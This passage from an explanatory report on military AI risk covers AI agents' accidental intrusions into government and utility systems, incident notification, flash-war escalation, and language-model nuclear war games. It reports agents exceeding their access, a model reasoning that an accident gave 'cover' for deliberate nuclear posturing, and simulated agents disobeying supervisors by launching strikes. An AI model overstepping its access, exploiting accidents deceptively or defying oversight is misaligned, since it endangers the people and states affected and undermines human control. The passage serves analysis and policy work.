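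The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Another is to consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cyber incidents, breaching safety duties or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

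The full review is unpublished, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The public can't tell whether it criticised the government's own handling of the email. A deadline would shorten the 29 days OpenAI took to report, but would do little about a warning that sits unread in an inbox or takes a week to reach anyone senior.

### How a rival might read an accident

Australia is an American ally, and the breach happened in peacetime. Suppose instead that countries A and B are already close to war, and an agent that a company in country A is testing breaks into the power company from the earlier example, which is in country B and supplies an air base.

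The copied credentials, file listings and test file that the agent leaves behind would look like espionage. Four separate attempts, like those Claude made against one company, would look like a determined campaign. The power company's servers would hold no record that someone in A had told the agent it was in a simulation.

The true explanation, that it was only a test, would also sound like a lie, because a guilty government might say the same. The Chinese group in 2025 had told Claude that its work was defensive security testing, and many of the attackers Britain is now seeing use software originally built for such tests. If A is the United States, B's leaders would also know that companies such as Google and OpenAI supply its armed forces, and they might not accept that a company's agent had nothing to do with the state.

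A sincere denial could make matters worse. Between 19 June and the discovery that summer, OpenAI apparently did not know that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, so the American government could hardly have known either. If B's leaders had asked A's leaders about a similar intrusion during those weeks, A would have denied it in good faith, and the denial would have looked like a lie once the company found the record.

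States usually tolerate a lot of spying without going to war, and none of the 2026 accidents is known to have caused a confrontation. In ordinary times, B would probably complain and fix the vulnerability. The danger is greatest when war already seems likely and the agent has entered a system that B would need in a war, such as a power supply, an air-defence network or a nuclear command system.

### What logs and notification could do

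Good logs could support the innocent explanation. An agent's transcript can include its instructions, every action it took and its written reasoning. B's engineers could compare the times and files in the transcript with their own server records, and use it to remove whatever the agent left behind. ASD (2026), guidance from Australia's signals intelligence agency, advises organisations to log agents' actions and keep a way to halt them.

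But B can't easily tell whether A has handed over the whole log, or whether the log is genuine. A company could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a neutral body, so that others could later check whether anyone had altered them. Even then, A could have a second agent in the same network, or its intelligence service could have copied what the first one found. Sharing logs can also expose victims, which is why Anthropic planned to release only one transcript at first, lightly redacted.

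First accounts are also often wrong. Anthropic first reported three incidents and later four, and changed its explanation within weeks. OpenAI had to add four more services to its account of the Hugging Face breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). If A told B that its agent had touched nothing else and then had to correct itself, B would be less likely to believe what A said next. A's first message should therefore claim only what B can check and state what A does not yet know.

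The timing of the message matters at least as much as its content. If A tells B about an intrusion that B has not found, A gives up its access and exposes its own mistake, which a spy would be unlikely to do. If A sends the same message after B's engineers have found the intrusion, it looks like an excuse. The victims in Anthropic's tests had mostly not noticed anything, so A would often have time to tell B first, but only if A's companies were watching their agents as they ran. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Services Australia, much longer than the 13-day Cuban missile crisis.

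Early notification has its own risk, because it tells nervous leaders about an intrusion they might never have discovered. A's government would still be unwise to wait until the crisis has passed, however tempting that might be, because B could find the intrusion at any moment and would then have good reason to think that A had hidden it.

Companies can't be relied on to disclose incidents unprompted. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki site only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026), and Google confirmed its three intrusions the same day the Wall Street Journal revealed them. A legal deadline such as Australia's would help, but it would cover only reports to the Australian government. An American company that finds its agent in a rival's power grid needs to know whom to call in the US government, which in turn needs a contact in the rival's government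 who will answer at night and can reach the leadership within the hour. Even in a friendly country, the Medicare email, sent to a public inbox, took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Notification would work much less well for a state's own operations. Suppose state A's cyber unit is approved to read a foreign power company's records, and its agent accidentally enters the company's control systems. To explain the accident, A would have to admit to spying, and the agent's logs would reveal how the unit works and what it was looking for. Many governments would rather say nothing, so most of the protection against accidents by military agents has to come from limiting which systems they can reach.

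## War games that test escalation

The accidental intrusions of 2026 went undetected for weeks or months. If two states' automated systems began responding to each other, a crisis could escalate in minutes, before any leader knew it had started. Nobody has seen this happen between nuclear powers, so researchers study the danger with war games, in which players act as governments or commanders. The newest games use language models as the players.

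### How machines could outrun their commanders

Suppose country A flies a surveillance drone near country B's coast, and B's radar locks on to it. The drone's software jams the radar, as its programmers intended. B's air-defence software treats jamming as the start of a raid, so it switches on every other radar along the coast and readies the missile launchers. Software on A's ships classifies this as preparation to fire and launches armed drones. If each response takes 15 seconds, the exchange takes about a minute and ends before the duty officers know why the first radar came on.

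This is inadvertent escalation, because leaders did not intend the result of the rules they deliberately chose. Each rule probably looked sensible to the people who approved it, and no machine malfunctioned.

How far such an exchange escalates depends on how much stronger each response is than the last and how many responses occur before a person intervenes. If each is 20 percent stronger, the force grows about 38-fold (1.2²⁰) after twenty responses. Leaders have almost three weeks to notice the pattern if there is one response a day, but only five minutes if there is one every 15 seconds. If each response is instead 20 percent weaker than the last, the exchange dies out, and it does so sooner at machine speed. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly because it leaves little time to correct rules that cause overreaction.

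CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears of such "flash wars". The term recalls the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent before they largely recovered, all within an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading during a crash, but rival armed forces have no shared way to halt their systems. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, warns that competition could push armed forces to hand control to machines, even though people might then struggle to manage escalation or end the war.

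A chain of automatic responses stops at the first step that requires a person. In the example, B could let software jam drones and shoot down incoming missiles but require an officer's approval before firing at A's ships. B would lose little protection, and the chain would stop before it reached A's territory or crews.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game run by RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon. In an invented crisis in East Asia, human players made the political decisions and chose how much freedom to give their autonomous forces. The speed of those forces led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can show how this might happen but cannot establish how often it would.

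Wong and colleagues recommended that planners evaluate how new systems, and new ways of using them, could escalate a conflict. Ordinary weapon reviews are poorly suited to this because they examine one side's weapon, while the danger comes from how it interacts with the other side's. In its discussion of the game, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, adds that machines will have to deter both people and other machines. A warship can turn away to signal restraint to a human captain, but software that tracks only range and speed may not recognize the signal.

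### Eight nations run by language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes war games without human players. In each game, copies of one language model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, chosen from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, ten times each, from three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack.

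The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average daily score rose from about 10 to 26.

The score can mislead because fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. GPT-4 averaged 9.8 in the neutral situation without a single violent act, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 despite using violence and occasionally nuclear weapons. Percentages can also mislead. Nuclear attacks made up 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral situation, but that amounts to 1.2 attacks per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks from any starting point, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training launched about 20 per game.

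Starting the war game with a cyberattack did not consistently change escalation scores. GPT-4's average score was slightly higher than in the neutral situation and GPT-3.5's was slightly lower, but both differences were within wide margins of error.

The researchers did not tell the models they were in a simulation, and gave some nations conflicting goals. *Escalation Risks* therefore shows what these models did under one set of instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple, non-technical changes to the same game substantially reduced escalation. This is encouraging for careful users, but it also means that a careless instruction could undo the improvement.

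### Models compared with experts

Rivera's game had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, through a fictional crisis near Taiwan. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels, and each team recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second move, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the team had to plan its response. The researchers then had language models simulate whole teams playing the same game.

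Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only ten and nine, respectively. All the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automatic targeting.

GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels when the briefing listed the president's priorities as protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships, and avoiding escalation, in that order. Yet describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The simulated discussions also had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", which is a serious flaw when they stand in for discussions among staff who are supposed to challenge each other.

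### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the best-known study of newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear states in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

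Payne counted tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. Payne told Axios that the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

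The 95 percent figure probably overstates actual nuclear use. Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher steps are only threats. One demands surrender while targeting cities, and the other is a final warning. A model that jumped straight to either would count as having used a nuclear weapon.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. In games without one, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 percent of the time and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six of eight. Payne suspects that safety training had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance.

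But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some of which encouraged nuclear use. In one, each side read in its briefing that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The effect of the deadlines is therefore hard to separate from that of the scenario text. The scoring also rewarded aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so refusing to concede was partly a sound strategy.

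Payne's simulation also included accidents. After a nuclear-level move, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the action would be raised one to three steps, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that Payne's totals include the results. The criticism is fair, and Payne acknowledges that both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks were accidents of this kind. Even so, GPT-5.2 had deliberately chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other.

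The accidents are the part of the study closest to a real crisis between automated forces. The models could have admitted a mistake in their public statements, but in several of the passages Payne quotes, they considered how to exploit it. Claude, for example, reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government whose AI agent had broken into a rival's network by mistake would not want such a model drafting its explanation.

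Payne's escalation ladder includes no cyber operations, so the study cannot show how these models would react to an intruder in a nuclear command network. The omission matters because a leader who fears losing the ability to give orders has a reason to act before that happens.

### The same model in three tests

Two later studies put models in the role of adviser, which is closer to how armed forces might use them.

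Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in an invented contest. The model's country is the only one with nuclear weapons, the rival cannot retaliate, and launching wins immediately. The prompt stresses winning and does not mention civilians. When its country was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the English prompt included an instruction to do all analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When the instruction was to analyse in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. Language made little difference to GPT-5.2 and several other models, which recommended launching almost every time.

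In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real nuclear-armed states in 76 kinds of crisis. The researchers come from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has also worked on military decision software. The models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, but nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 percent.

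GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear state through 14 games | Crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of games, never chose all-out nuclear war |
| Touchent | Advise on one move against a rival that cannot retaliate | Recommended a nuclear launch in all 90 English runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise real states, choosing from five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

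The rows measure different things, but their results differ too much to support a general claim that GPT-5.2 is hawkish or dovish. Payne's rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, and Touchent made launching the winning move. Jensen and colleagues offered no such reward. This supports Shoker and Dorsey's case for testing a whole system as its staff will use it.

The models in the benchmark also answered inconsistently. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one confident answer and not know that the next might differ. Running each question several times and showing how much the answers vary would be an easy safeguard, although a model can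 also be consistently wrong.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. Averaged across the models, 31 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when advising North Korea, compared with about 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap might reflect bias or real differences in doctrine. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so the results don't show whether the models recommend nuclear threats more or less often than people would.

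### Presidents and advisers

No armed force is known to give a language model the role of president, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes it. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that treating model-only games as war games is a category error, because war games are meant to show how people think under pressure and a game without people provides data only about the models. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because models learn from published strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

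This is a strong objection to using the games to predict how a human crisis would unfold. It is a much weaker reason to ignore them when deciding whether to give a model to a planning staff, because the buyer needs to know how the model behaves. Payne expects AI to influence the choice of targets, assessments of escalation and communication in a crisis, even if people keep the authority to launch. Rivera and colleagues add that leaders overloaded with information may come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge.

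There is some evidence that advice can sway people, including the experiment in which US cadets changed their moral judgments after hearing an adviser. But none of the games with language models measured whether a model's advice changed a person's decision about escalation. Researchers could test this by rerunning Lamparth's crisis scenario with expert teams, giving some a cautious AI adviser, some an aggressive one and some none. If the teams' choices followed the advice, the results of the model-only games would matter much more.

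Supervision can also fail when the model ignores the person. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models in which simulated agents sometimes disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. An instruction not to launch is therefore a much weaker safeguard than keeping the software disconnected from any system that can launch a strike.

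### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have agreed more widely on keeping people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons than on almost anything else in military AI. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having made some such commitment. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their statement is not a treaty and includes no inspections.

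The US defence act passed in December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision carries no penalty. The Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would go further and ban AI from making that decision.

These commitments concern the last step, the decision on how to respond. Before a president makes it, sensors detect an apparent launch, software and analysts judge whether it is real, and staff list possible responses. A language model could summarise the warning, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the options without breaking a promise that a person will make the decision.

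The best-known case of a person preventing a possible nuclear disaster happened at one of these earlier steps. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. If software had passed the alarm straight to the Soviet leaders, people would still have controlled the decision to launch, but with false information and only minutes to decide.

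The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review came closest to covering this. It promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis, but the promise does not limit what software may do there or require anyone to check its output against other evidence. An analyst who forwarded a model's summary unread could arguably satisfy it. If a model's list of options left out waiting for a second radar to confirm the attack, the president could still wait, but might not think of it in the few minutes available.
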